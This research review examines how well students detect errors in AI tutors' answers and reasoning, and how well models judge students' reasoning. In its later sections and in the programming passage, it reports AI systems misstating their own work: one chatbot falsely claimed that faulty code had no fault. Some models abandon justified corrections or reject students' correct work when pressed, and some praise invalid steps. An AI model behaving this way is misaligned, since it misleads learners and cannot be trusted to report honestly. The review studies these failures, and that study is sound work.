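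Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. If the groups were otherwise alike, the errors reduced the number of correct answers by at least half. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Some learners may have spotted an error without reporting it, but if most had done so, their scores probably would not have fallen so far. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability.

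Non-native English speakers and people with less experience with chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics lost more marks when errors occurred. People who knew less statistics had fewer other ways to reach the answer, which would explain their larger losses, but the reason for the gender difference is unclear.

Some learners missed errors because they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't protect someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others, particularly those new to the topic, missed errors because they assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors.

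Because the planted errors were factual, a learner who believed one could easily get a wrong answer and so have a reason to check the explanation again. When the tutor's answer is right but its reasoning is faulty, the learner doesn't have that reason to check, and their practice score doesn't fall.

Students might therefore notice even fewer than 15% of the unsound steps behind right answers. But the rate could be higher, because a careful reader can sometimes see that a step doesn't follow, whereas a false fact may look no different from a true one. Learners can get better at spotting faulty logic when there is less to read, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

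### Checking takes the knowledge the student lacks

A student can check a step only if she knows the rule that permits it, and that rule is often what she came to the tutor to learn. Students who need less help from the tutor are therefore better able to catch its mistakes.

In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) studied a class of 20 trainee physics teachers. The trainees first tried to work out the electric field near a charged rod, which requires calculus. Each then asked an AI to solve the problem and read its solution once. The researchers checked all 20 solutions and found them correct. No trainee accepted a solution outright, but 16 leaned towards accepting it after a check or two.

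The eight trainees who had solved at least part of the problem examined things like the signs, the units and the logic of the procedure. The other 12 had trouble following the mathematics, and one said they couldn't accept the integration steps without understanding them. Both groups were cautious, but only the first could have found a mistake if there had been one. Ten of the 12 who struggled still leaned towards accepting the solution.

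Students can also use checks that take less knowledge, but these miss more errors. A student who compares only the final answer with the textbook's will miss any unsound working that led to a right answer. Comparing the whole solution with a model solution should do better, but *Motivating reflection in problem solving* (2025) found that some physics students did this by looking for matching surface features, such as a particular expression halfway down the page, and struggled when those features didn't match. A student who checks an AI's working this way could reject a sound solution that takes a different route, or accept an unsound one that shares a few lines with the model solution.

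Solving the problem independently is a stronger check, but it fails when the student and the AI make the same mistake. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, mention a student who solved an engineering problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution. The two answers matched, and both were wrong. The student knew the AI's solution was wrong but was unsure how to proceed.

Students sometimes catch errors in real conversations. In one example from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT told a student that the mean of some scores was 11. The student, who already had a number to compare with, asked whether it should be 12.167, and ChatGPT corrected itself. Another student, who was counting subsets drawn from two sets, asked whether it mattered that the number 6 was in both. It did, and ChatGPT had overlooked it. The second catch is more encouraging because the student found a gap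 in the reasoning just by reading the question carefully.

Students can also partly get around this problem by trying the tutor's rule on a new case and finding the answer another way. For example, crossing out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, or about 0.11, but a calculator gives about 0.33 for 13/39. A student can do this without understanding common factors, but she has to work out what general rule the tutor used and be suspicious enough to test it.

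Programming students have a check of this kind because they can run their code. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that repeatedly failed to fix faulty code, then claimed that the code had no fault and the exercise therefore had no solution. Other students received replies that contradicted the program testing their code. The test results gave these students a reason to doubt the chatbot but didn't show them what was wrong. Tests also can't reveal a tutor's bad explanation of code that works.

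### True theorems with faulty proofs

Research on proofs is the closest match to the problem of right answers with faulty reasoning. When someone reads a faulty proof of a theorem they know to be true, only the reasoning is in question.

*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) describes a study in which eight undergraduates taking a first course on proofs read four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written the arguments, only one of which was valid.

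One of the faulty arguments starts with n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The last step asserts what the argument is supposed to prove. With 4 in place of 3, the same argument would lead to a false conclusion, since 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not. Another argument assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² must be one as well, which is the converse of the theorem. On a first reading, only two of the eight students rejected this argument, and four accepted it. One student who still accepted it at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four arguments to understand.

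At first, the students judged 46% of the arguments correctly and 25% incorrectly, and were unsure about the rest. They rejected the three faulty arguments in only 10 of 24 judgements. By the end of the interview, after rereading the arguments and discussing them with the interviewer, they judged 81% correctly and rejected the faulty ones in 18 of 24 judgements.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks. The number of faulty arguments that students accepted fell only from eight to six. Much of the improvement probably came from undecided students making up their minds, because the interviewer didn't allow "unsure" as a final answer. The interviewer was also the students' own instructor and asked and answered questions throughout, which is help that a student reading alone doesn't have.

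The students said they checked the arguments carefully and step by step, but they mostly noticed small errors in notation or calculation and missed larger errors in an argument's structure. One student spent 15 minutes on the first argument, which was faulty, and judged it to be a proof with a minor notational error.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians. Three of the six had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 of their judgements, but the students rejected them in only 26 of 54, or 48%.

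One of the three purported proofs reaches a true conclusion, that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. But it includes the false statement that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the proof.

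Haste doesn't seem to explain the students' mistakes, since their reading times did not differ significantly from the mathematicians'. Students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring ones. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why each line follows from the one before. If so, students are less likely than mathematicians to check the steps between lines, where reasoning often goes wrong even when each line looks fine.

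Weber (2008) writes that, according to earlier research, even mathematics majors and mathematics teachers lack the ability to tell whether an argument is a valid proof. In a later study by Weber, which Inglis and Alcock summarise, few successful undergraduates thought that checking some examples could prove a general statement, but many accepted invalid arguments set out as logical deductions. AI tutors usually set out their working as logical deductions too.

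Even experts disagree about borderline cases. Five of 12 mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden considered valid, some for reasons of style.

Both studies of students were small, and neither included school pupils. The studies may also overstate how vigilant students are, because participants knew that their task was to judge whether the arguments were valid. Inglis and Alcock point out that people who read a proof to understand it usually start by assuming it is correct. Students reading a tutor's explanation are likely to do the same.

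### Judging an AI's solutions

Results vary widely when students judge AI-written solutions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions with answers and brief explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. Thirty-six students rejected one of these and 34 rejected the other, a success rate of 92%. But students also rejected the two correct solutions in 16 of 76 judgements, or 21%.

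In the paper's data, engineering students appear to detect wrong solutions reliably, at least for the questions tested, although the paper concludes that they do not. They made more mistakes on the correct solutions. Students who used AI more often tended to judge less accurately, but this is weak evidence because there were only four questions, and weaker students may use AI more.

These students had advantages that Li's learners lacked. They had taken or were taking a course in the subject, they had to judge every solution, and they could choose their own option and check whether the AI's matched. Comparing options wouldn't reveal faulty reasoning behind a right answer, so the 92% can't be applied to those cases.

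Longer solutions are harder to judge, as Talkington and Molzahn found in an exam at Georgia Tech. They gave 30 students in a power engineering course a solution by OpenAI's o1 model and asked them to find, explain and correct its errors. Eleven students found all three errors, but seven found none.

A student who only redid the calculations would have missed the main error, because the arithmetic was mostly correct and the fault was in a plausible choice of strategy. The task was to add components to a circuit so that the source supplied as little reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) as possible. The load's demand for reactive power varied from −36 to 60 units. The model chose components that reduced the source's supply to zero at both ends of this range but left it at 48 units in the middle. Reducing it to zero a quarter of the way in from each end instead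 would have halved the maximum to 24 units.

In 2023, most students in the same course had found the errors in solutions by the older GPT-4. The problems and students were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But as models improve, their errors may well become rarer and harder for students to see. Talkington and Molzahn report that OpenAI's next model, o3, did far better on all their problems.

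Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people reading ChatGPT's answers to programming questions missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. The version of ChatGPT used in that study is now old too.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in AI feedback on statistics exams. Some are easy to notice and mainly waste a student's time, while others come in convincing explanations that can teach a wrong idea without the student realising. In eight pieces of feedback, for example, the AI confused ordinal data (ordered categories, such as exam grades) with nominal data (unordered categories, such as eye colours). The researchers used their own judgement to classify the errors and didn't test which ones students noticed.

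### Whether warnings and training help

A general warning is probably not enough. Warnings did little to help people who read stories containing false facts, and even the Georgia Tech students, who knew the solution was wrong, often couldn't say where the error was. None of these studies of AI solutions compared students who were warned with students who weren't, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

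Warnings could also make students reject sound working. The engineering students rejected a fifth of the correct solutions. A student who distrusted every solution would catch every error but learn nothing from the tutor. Any test of a warning should include sound solutions and count how many students reject them.

Practice at criticising solutions looks more promising. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of three physics students, who first prepared for about half an hour. Fifteen groups solved a problem about a ball rolling down a slope. The other nine read an AI's solution to the same problem and answered 15 questions about it, on aspects such as its physics, mathematics and logic. All the groups then judged an AI's solution to a harder problem about a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl.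 That solution skipped the numerical calculation needed to draw the graph the problem asked for.

Many of the groups that had prepared by solving a problem accepted the AI's solution because it looked polished, and several others criticised it on the basis of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised criticism were more likely to find faults that experts had also found, such as the skipped calculation and an undefined symbol. But the researchers describe these patterns without counting them. Whole lab classes seem to have prepared in the same way, so differences between the classes could partly explain the results. The practice questions also covered the same five categories as the final task, which gave those groups an advantage.

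Students could also learn to ask how each line follows from the one before, as the mathematicians seemed to do. Inglis and Alcock suggest adapting short lessons in self-explanation, which teach students to explain a text to themselves as they read. In an earlier experiment they cite, such a lesson raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%, but finding a false step in a text may be harder than understanding it.

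## Why do students trust a confident source?

Trusting a teacher is usually reasonable. A pupil doesn't have time to derive every rule in the syllabus, and her teacher is far more likely to know which rules are right. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some professional mathematicians also sometimes become highly confident of a result on authority, and sometimes read a proof without becoming fully convinced. An AI tutor earns trust mainly by giving right answers and explaining them fluently, but neither is strong evidence that its reasoning is sound.

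### What a good record shows

Even young children seem to consider how reliable a person has been. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues) cites a 2005 study by Koenig and Harris which found that preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers. Adults judge software similarly. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) summarises research in which people were more willing to follow an algorithm that had been right before. It adds that advisers need to give many pieces of good advice to build a reputation and can lose it after a couple of bad ones.

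Judging a tutor by its past answers is a sensible way to predict whether its next answer will be right. It is a poorer way to judge the tutor's reasoning, because a faulty step damages its reputation only if someone notices it, and people often notice because the answer is wrong.

Suppose a student wonders whether her tutor is using a sound method, which always gives the right answer, or a particular faulty one, which gives it with probability r. If she starts with even odds, then after n independent right answers the odds in favour of the sound method are

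(1/r)ⁿ to 1.

Crossing out matching digits works for only one in 180 of the fractions described earlier, so a right answer on a randomly chosen one is 180 times as likely to come from a sound method as from that trick. But if a faulty method fails only once in a hundred problems, 100 right answers in a row are only about 2.7 times as likely to come from a sound method. A student who began by thinking the two methods equally likely could then be at least 99% sure of the next answer, but only about 73% sure that the method is sound. Some faults never show up in the answers. Dividing x² = 5x by x gives the larger solution, x = 5, but loses x = 0, so if the question asks only for the larger solution, the answer won't reveal the fault.

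The engineering results from Gull and colleagues allow a rough test of this argument. If right answers are evidence of sound working, more accurate models should have fewer flagged calculations behind their right answers, and they generally do. Ranking the eleven models by accuracy and by lowest rate of flagged calculations gives a correlation of about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A good record therefore counts in favour of a tutor's working, although the two most accurate models had very different rates of flagged calculations.

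A tutor's record of right answers is even weaker evidence of understanding if the tutor has an answer key. GPT-4o had one in the physics experiment described earlier, so its right answers were poor evidence that it understood the physics. Human teachers use answer keys too, but students can also watch them tackle unfamiliar problems, and a teacher who taught a bad rule would probably see students get homework problems wrong because of it.

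### When a name makes an argument more convincing

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's reputation changes how convincing people find an argument. They showed three arguments to 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates, deciding at random each time whether to reveal the source. Readers rated how much each argument persuaded them, from 0% to 100%.

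In the first argument, which was informal, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers suggested that π probably contains a million sevens in a row, because its digits behave as if they were random. In the second, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood offered a diagram as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The third was a formal textbook proof about prime numbers.

| Argument | Readers | Average rating, source hidden | Average rating, source named |
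|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's informal argument | Mathematicians | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| Gowers's informal argument | Students | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Littlewood's diagram | Mathematicians | 36.1% | 53.4% |
| Littlewood's diagram | Students | 40.8% | 34.3% |
| Textbook proof | Mathematicians | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Textbook proof | Students | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Mathematicians found the first two arguments more convincing when they knew who had written them. Naming the source made no significant difference to how convincing they found the textbook proof. The textbook might have carried less authority than a famous mathematician, so the researchers gave 71 other mathematicians a harder proof by George Pólya, who was also famous. It scored 78.7% both with and without his name. In a third experiment, they told 214 mathematicians to use only the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood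 still raised ratings by 11 to 12 percentage points.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that authority matters only when readers still have doubts after reading an argument. If so, it should influence beginners most, since they are unsure about so much of what they read. But the evidence from students is thin. Their ratings averaged 4.7 points higher with Gowers's name, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that his name influenced students depends on analysing their ratings together with those of the mathematicians.

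Littlewood's name did not make students more convinced by his diagram. Many commented that a picture is not a proof, and some said they had been taught this. This rule was cruder than the one mathematicians used, but it seems to have kept the name from swaying students. None of the three arguments contained a planted error, so these experiments can't show whether a famous name makes readers more likely to miss a false step.

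### Lessons that seem complete

Trust in a teacher can also affect what students look for. Bonawitz and colleagues reason that if a helpful adult who knows a toy well shows a child one thing it does, the child can infer that it does nothing else, because the adult would have shown her any other functions.

For example, suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or several. She thinks an adult who knew of several would stop after showing one just 10% of the time. If the adult stops after one, the child should conclude that a single function is ten times as likely as several. If a stranger sets off one function by accident, she shouldn't conclude this, because the stranger wouldn't know about any others.

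The researchers tested this with 85 preschoolers and a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. One group watched an adult deliberately demonstrate the squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw an adult discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

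The children then played with the toy. Those given the complete lesson found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with 1.3 after the interrupted lesson, 1.2 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration. Fascination with the squeak can't fully explain this, because the children in the interrupted lesson had seen exactly the same thing.

In a second experiment, with 64 children, some overheard the adult teaching another child and others overheard her teaching a parent. The first group went on to find 0.75 other functions on average, and the second found 1.31. The researchers think children assume that a lesson for another child also suits them, but acknowledge that the children might have paid less attention to the parent's lesson.

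The same inference could lead a student to overlook a missing condition. If a tutor divides both sides of an equation by x without mentioning zero, the student may reasonably assume that no condition is needed. That assumption is fairly safe with a teacher who knows the subject and chooses examples carefully, but a language model may omit the condition because explanations in its training text often did. This argument extrapolates from four- and five-year-olds playing with a toy, and what the adult showed them was true.

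### Clear explanations and the feeling of understanding

Students also judge how much they have learned from a lesson by its fluency, or how easily it presents information. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues write in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* that fluency often misleads them. In a 2013 experiment, Carpenter and other colleagues showed students a short video of a science lecture, delivered either fluently or in a fumbling style. According to Times Higher Education's *Great lecture*, students rated the fluent lecturer as better prepared and more effective but didn't learn significantly more from the fluent version. Those who saw it were disappointed with their test scores.

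Results could differ in a real course. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that students might skip a fumbling lecturer's classes or let their minds wander. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) also found that fluency in online lectures affected how much students thought they had learned, but not how much they had actually learned. However, *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) found that fluency can affect learning as well.

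Fluency may be especially misleading with an AI tutor. A human teacher who is unsure of a step will often hesitate, but a model usually writes an invalid step as smoothly as a valid one.

People also tend to overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then to explain step by step how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying. The illusion was much weaker for procedures, so a student may judge quite accurately whether she can carry out a tutor's method but still overrate her grasp of why it works. BPS Research Digest quotes advice that students should ask whether they can explain the material clearly themselves. For a student who has learned to cross out digits, a clear explanation would have to include why the rule works.

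### How explanations affect trust in AI advice

Experiments on AI advice have mostly tested whether people accept a conclusion, not whether they learn a method. But they still help show how closely people read the explanations that come with the advice.

Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 American adults to rate the truth of ten health statements, showed them an AI's verdict on each, and let them change their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, another saw them with plausible explanations, and a third saw the verdicts with bad explanations, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion, or discuss cats when the statement was about humans.

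On average across the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's view when they saw only its verdict, 60% when they also saw a bad explanation, and 69% when they also saw a plausible one. Nobody rated the statements twice without advice, so some of these people might have changed their ratings anyway. But that applies to all three groups, and the similarity of the first two figures suggests that bad explanations did little to change how persuasive the AI was.

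Wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with plausible explanations. The AI was wrong about five of the statements, and most people were right about three of those five before seeing its advice. Plausible explanations turned the majority view wrong on all three, while verdicts alone did so on none.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found signs that people notice bad logic. In their experiment, 1,192 adults rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. But when the explanation didn't logically support the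 verdict, people believed the false headlines less (estimated effect −0.35, p = .02).

This is evidence against the idea that people blindly accept whatever an AI tells them, but it is weaker than the abstract suggests. When the AI called a true headline false, an unconvincing explanation should have left people believing the headline more. Instead, the estimate was again negative (−0.31), although this could be due to chance (p = .13). Illogical explanations may have made people more doubtful of both true and false headlines. The AI's conclusions were also wrong, so people may have had other reasons to reject them. A student whose tutor gives the right answer can object only to the reasoning.

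Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, which is not a significant difference. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points overall because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

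Some participants also saw the same model's separate conclusions from the car's photographs alone and from its specifications alone. When these two conclusions matched, seeing them raised agreement with correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its conclusions matched. A student who asks a tutor for a second explanation of an answer could be similarly reassured when it agrees with the first, even though both came from the same model. However, pricing a car differs from learning algebra, and the participants got no feedback that could help them learn when the AI was unreliable.

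People may not read an explanation closely if they already have the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. In the first of three experiments, a simulated AI recommended a meal and gave a reason, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. People made better choices with this help, but later questions about the same facts showed that they had learned no more than when they chose alone and were told only whether they were right.

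In the third experiment, the AI gave the reason but no recommendation, so people had to use the reason to work out the answer. Their learning averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible improvement, compared with 0.14 when people were told only whether they were right. The result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants.

A student who skims the working and takes only the answer won't pick up a bad rule from it, but she will also learn little from the tutor's sound explanations. The simulated AI was always right, so these experiments can't show what happens when people read a faulty explanation closely. Close readers might notice the fault, or they might learn it more thoroughly.

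### Does distrust protect students?

Some students distrust AI, which should make them harder to mislead if they act on that distrust. In the statistics chatbot study, learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors. But what people say about AI only roughly predicts how they respond to it.

Sergeeva and colleagues asked participants about their general attitude to AI assistants. Nearly 60% of the points they made were positive, 21% were negative and 16% expressed caution. Only 5% described AI as unreliable. The participants were American adults in 2023, so the figures can't show how many students distrust AI tutors today.

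In the group that received bad explanations, 42% criticised the quality of the advice. Yet 41% to 79% of the group moved towards the AI's view, depending on the statement. These figures don't prove that the critics were the ones who moved, since most of the group did not criticise the advice.

The correlation between people's stated trust in the AI and the change in their ratings, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, averaged about 0.30 across the ten statements for people who saw only verdicts, 0.27 for those who saw bad explanations and 0.18 for those who saw plausible ones. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people judge a plausible explanation on its merits, so someone can distrust an AI and still think it has made a good point.

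Danry and colleagues found a clearer link. When the AI gave wrong verdicts without explanations, people who trusted AI more were more likely to believe them, and adding explanations did not significantly change this. But both studies asked about trust after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because the AI had persuaded them. When the AI called a false headline true and explained why, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic tended to believe it more.

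Distrust seems to give students some protection, but when the tutor's answer is right, distrust can help only if it leads them to check the steps.

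## Does an AI tutor catch a student who is right for the wrong reason?

A student with a faulty method may well get the next exercise right using it. If her tutor checks only the answer, it will tell her she is correct, and she will take that as approval of the method too. To catch the fault, the tutor has to judge her reasoning. Current models can often do this if the student explains what she did, but they also find fault with sound reasoning. Some drop a justified correction when the student objects.

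### Right answers from a wrong rule

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, analysed 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools. Each student chose an answer and wrote a short explanation, which expert raters judged. The responses included 343 right answers with flawed reasoning, which is 1.6% of all responses and about 2.7% of the right answers.

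Two questions produced 245 of the 343 cases, or 71%. One was (−8) − (−5). A student might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is correct, but the same reasoning also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

This rule works far more often than crossing out digits. Subtracting −b from −a gives b − a, and the rule gives the same answer whenever a is larger than b. It will be right about half the time for two different numbers picked at random, and every time on a worksheet that always puts the larger digit first.

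The other question asked for A in A/10 = 9/15. Some students got the right answer by noticing that 9 − 3 = 6, without thinking about proportion. The researchers also mention students who cross-multiplied mechanically. Cross-multiplying works on every problem of this kind, so if the raters counted those responses as flawed, some of the 107 cases on this question show shallow understanding rather than a wrong rule.

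Students can answer both questions by following a memorised procedure, but that alone doesn't explain the problem, because the remaining procedural questions had no higher rate of right answers with flawed reasoning than questions about concepts. Solving 2y = 24 is also procedural, yet it produced almost no such cases because the usual misunderstandings of equations don't lead to 12.

Imran and Bulathwela then tested whether models could spot the flawed reasoning in 61 of these right answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 51 of them, or 83.6%. Two small models the researchers had trained on Eedi responses caught fewer than 58%, even though they recognised wrong answers almost perfectly. An exploratory analysis suggested that when a small model missed a case, it had relied more on the student's answer than on the explanation.

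Gemini also missed more errors when the final answer was right. The researchers gave it 400 solutions to competition problems, all containing reasoning errors. It detected the error in 93.5% of those with a wrong final answer and 83% of those with a right one. Models wrote these solutions, so the gap could differ for students' work.

### False alarms

A tutor that looks for flawed reasoning will sometimes see it where there is none. Imran and Bulathwela report that Gemini raised about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine case it caught. They found that it mislabelled 6% of the right answers with sound reasoning. Of the 3,702 responses in the full test set, 61 had the right answer but flawed reasoning. Applying the 6% rate to the other 3,641 gives about 218 false alarms, against 51 genuine catches, which matches the reported ratio.

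But about 1,400 of those responses were wrong answers, which a tutor can identify from an answer key, so only the right answers need screening. The test set had 2,221 right answers with sound reasoning. Wrongly flagging 6% of them would produce 133 false alarms, or about 2.6 per catch. The 6% comes from a sample with only about 300 sound answers, so the true ratio could be anywhere from under 2 to about 4.

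The researchers' follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), let the language models choose "needs clarification" when an explanation was too brief to judge. The last column below applies the published rates to the right answers in the test set. BERT is a small model trained on Eedi responses, and Gemma 4 26B is a Google model that can run on a home computer.

| Model | Flawed reasoning caught | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged | False alarms per catch |
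|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 8.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.6% | 18.0% | 7.8 |

The follow-up gives Gemma's ratio as roughly 8 to 1. That ratio counts only right answers, so the comparable figure in the first paper is 2.6, not 4.3.

Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a model can't do this screening alone at any accuracy they foresee, and that a teacher must stay involved. Their results for BERT don't quite fit that conclusion, since about two in three of its flags would be correct. But it missed 26 of the 61 flawed cases. It had also trained on responses to the same questions, so it might do much worse on new questions.

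The harm from a false alarm depends on what the tutor does next. Telling a student that her sound method is wrong could lead her to abandon it, whereas asking her to explain a step takes a minute and may be useful practice anyway. Imran and Bulathwela therefore suggest that a tutor should respond to a suspicious explanation with a question. It could ask about a step the student left out, or set a similar problem on which the suspected rule fails. With Gemma, about 95% of students with flawed reasoning would get a flag or a request for clarification, but so would 38% of those with sound reasoning. The researchers generated follow-up questions for only seven cases and have not tried them on students.

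Giving Gemma a mark scheme, which described the reasoning a good answer should contain, also helped it avoid false alarms. Gemma wrongly flagged 18.0% of sound answers with the mark scheme and 25.4% without it, and caught the same number of flawed answers either way.

### Choosing numbers that expose the error

Question writers can prevent some of these cases. Imran and Bulathwela recommend working out what answer each common error would give, and changing the numbers if any error leads to the right answer. Replacing (−8) − (−5) with (−5) − (−8) makes the hidden misconception produce a wrong answer, which any tutor with an answer key can catch.

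However, a different error may go unnoticed with the new numbers. A student who believes that two minus signs always make the result positive would get (−5) − (−8) right by taking 5 from 8 and writing 3, but she would get (−8) − (−5) wrong. Setting both questions catches both students, so two well-chosen problems can work better than one.

The method works only for errors the question writer knows about, and the researchers haven't tested how many more misconceptions the revised questions would reveal. A tutor helping with homework can't choose the numbers in the exercise, but it can add a second problem.

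### Valid steps rejected, invalid ones praised

Tutors also have to judge reasoning partway through a problem, where a student may take a valid route that the answer key doesn't show. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". Using 516 unfinished proofs from a university tutoring program, each of seven models played a student, proposing the next step and giving reasons, and then played a tutor judging that step. The researchers checked the verdicts against a complete map of the valid steps. A step that reached a true statement by the wrong rule counted as incorrect.

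The models recognised nearly all the steps on the shortest route to the conclusion, but did much worse on the rest.

| Model | Valid but longer steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro approved most steps of either kind and Llama rejected most of them, so neither distinguished the two kinds well. Showing the tutor an expert's next step with its full justification barely changed the verdicts.

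All of these models are now old. Each also judged steps it had proposed itself, and a model may be especially likely to miss its own mistakes. A current model reading a human student's work could do considerably better.

In one exchange from the study, a tutor praised a simulated student who gave a correct step for the wrong reason. The proof contained "if S then D" and "not D", which together give "not S". (If snow always closes the school and the school is open, it hasn't snowed.) The student correctly proposed "not S", but claimed to get it by simplifying "if S then D", which is invalid. The tutor, which had the correct next step but not its justification, called the reasoning excellent. A second tutor reviewed that reply with the full justification available. It also praised the student, and suggested looking for a rule that would make the simplification work.

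*When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tutors repeatedly fail to catch students who are right for the wrong reason when the tutors have the correct step but not its derivation. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. A tutor whose answer key contains only answers also lacks the derivation.

A fuller answer key can cause the opposite mistake, in which the tutor rejects a correct answer because it doesn't match the key closely enough. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, GPT-4 had the instructors' solutions when it wrote feedback on 2,389 answers to a practice statistics exam. The researchers found errors in 167 pieces of feedback, or 7%. Thirty of these concerned correct answers. For example, ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays. GPT-4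 told them they were wrong and that the figure was 30 cents, probably because the instructors' solution used cents.

Newer models are much better at finding ordinary mistakes. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen recent models on simulated student solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. A program wrote the solutions and planted an error in some of them. When the student asked whether the work was correct, the models noticed the error and named the right step in 90% to 100% of cases. But the errors changed the results, for instance by swapping tension and compression, so a model could find them by solving the problem and comparing answers. That wouldn't work on a right answer with flawed reasoning. The researchers also didn't grade the explanations, so a model could name the right step and give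 a bad reason.

### When the student objects

A tutor that notices a fault also needs to point it out clearly. *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models confirmed right answers more readily than they told students they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.95 out of 1 for confirming right answers but 0.48 for correcting wrong ones. However, a reply that only hinted at the verdict scored 0.5, even though a hint can be good teaching.

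Students may also argue that their correct work is wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues tested this with a student who insisted that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result. On problems that a model had solved by itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 95.5% of the problems, confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The researchers didn't ask about correct work in a neutral way, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

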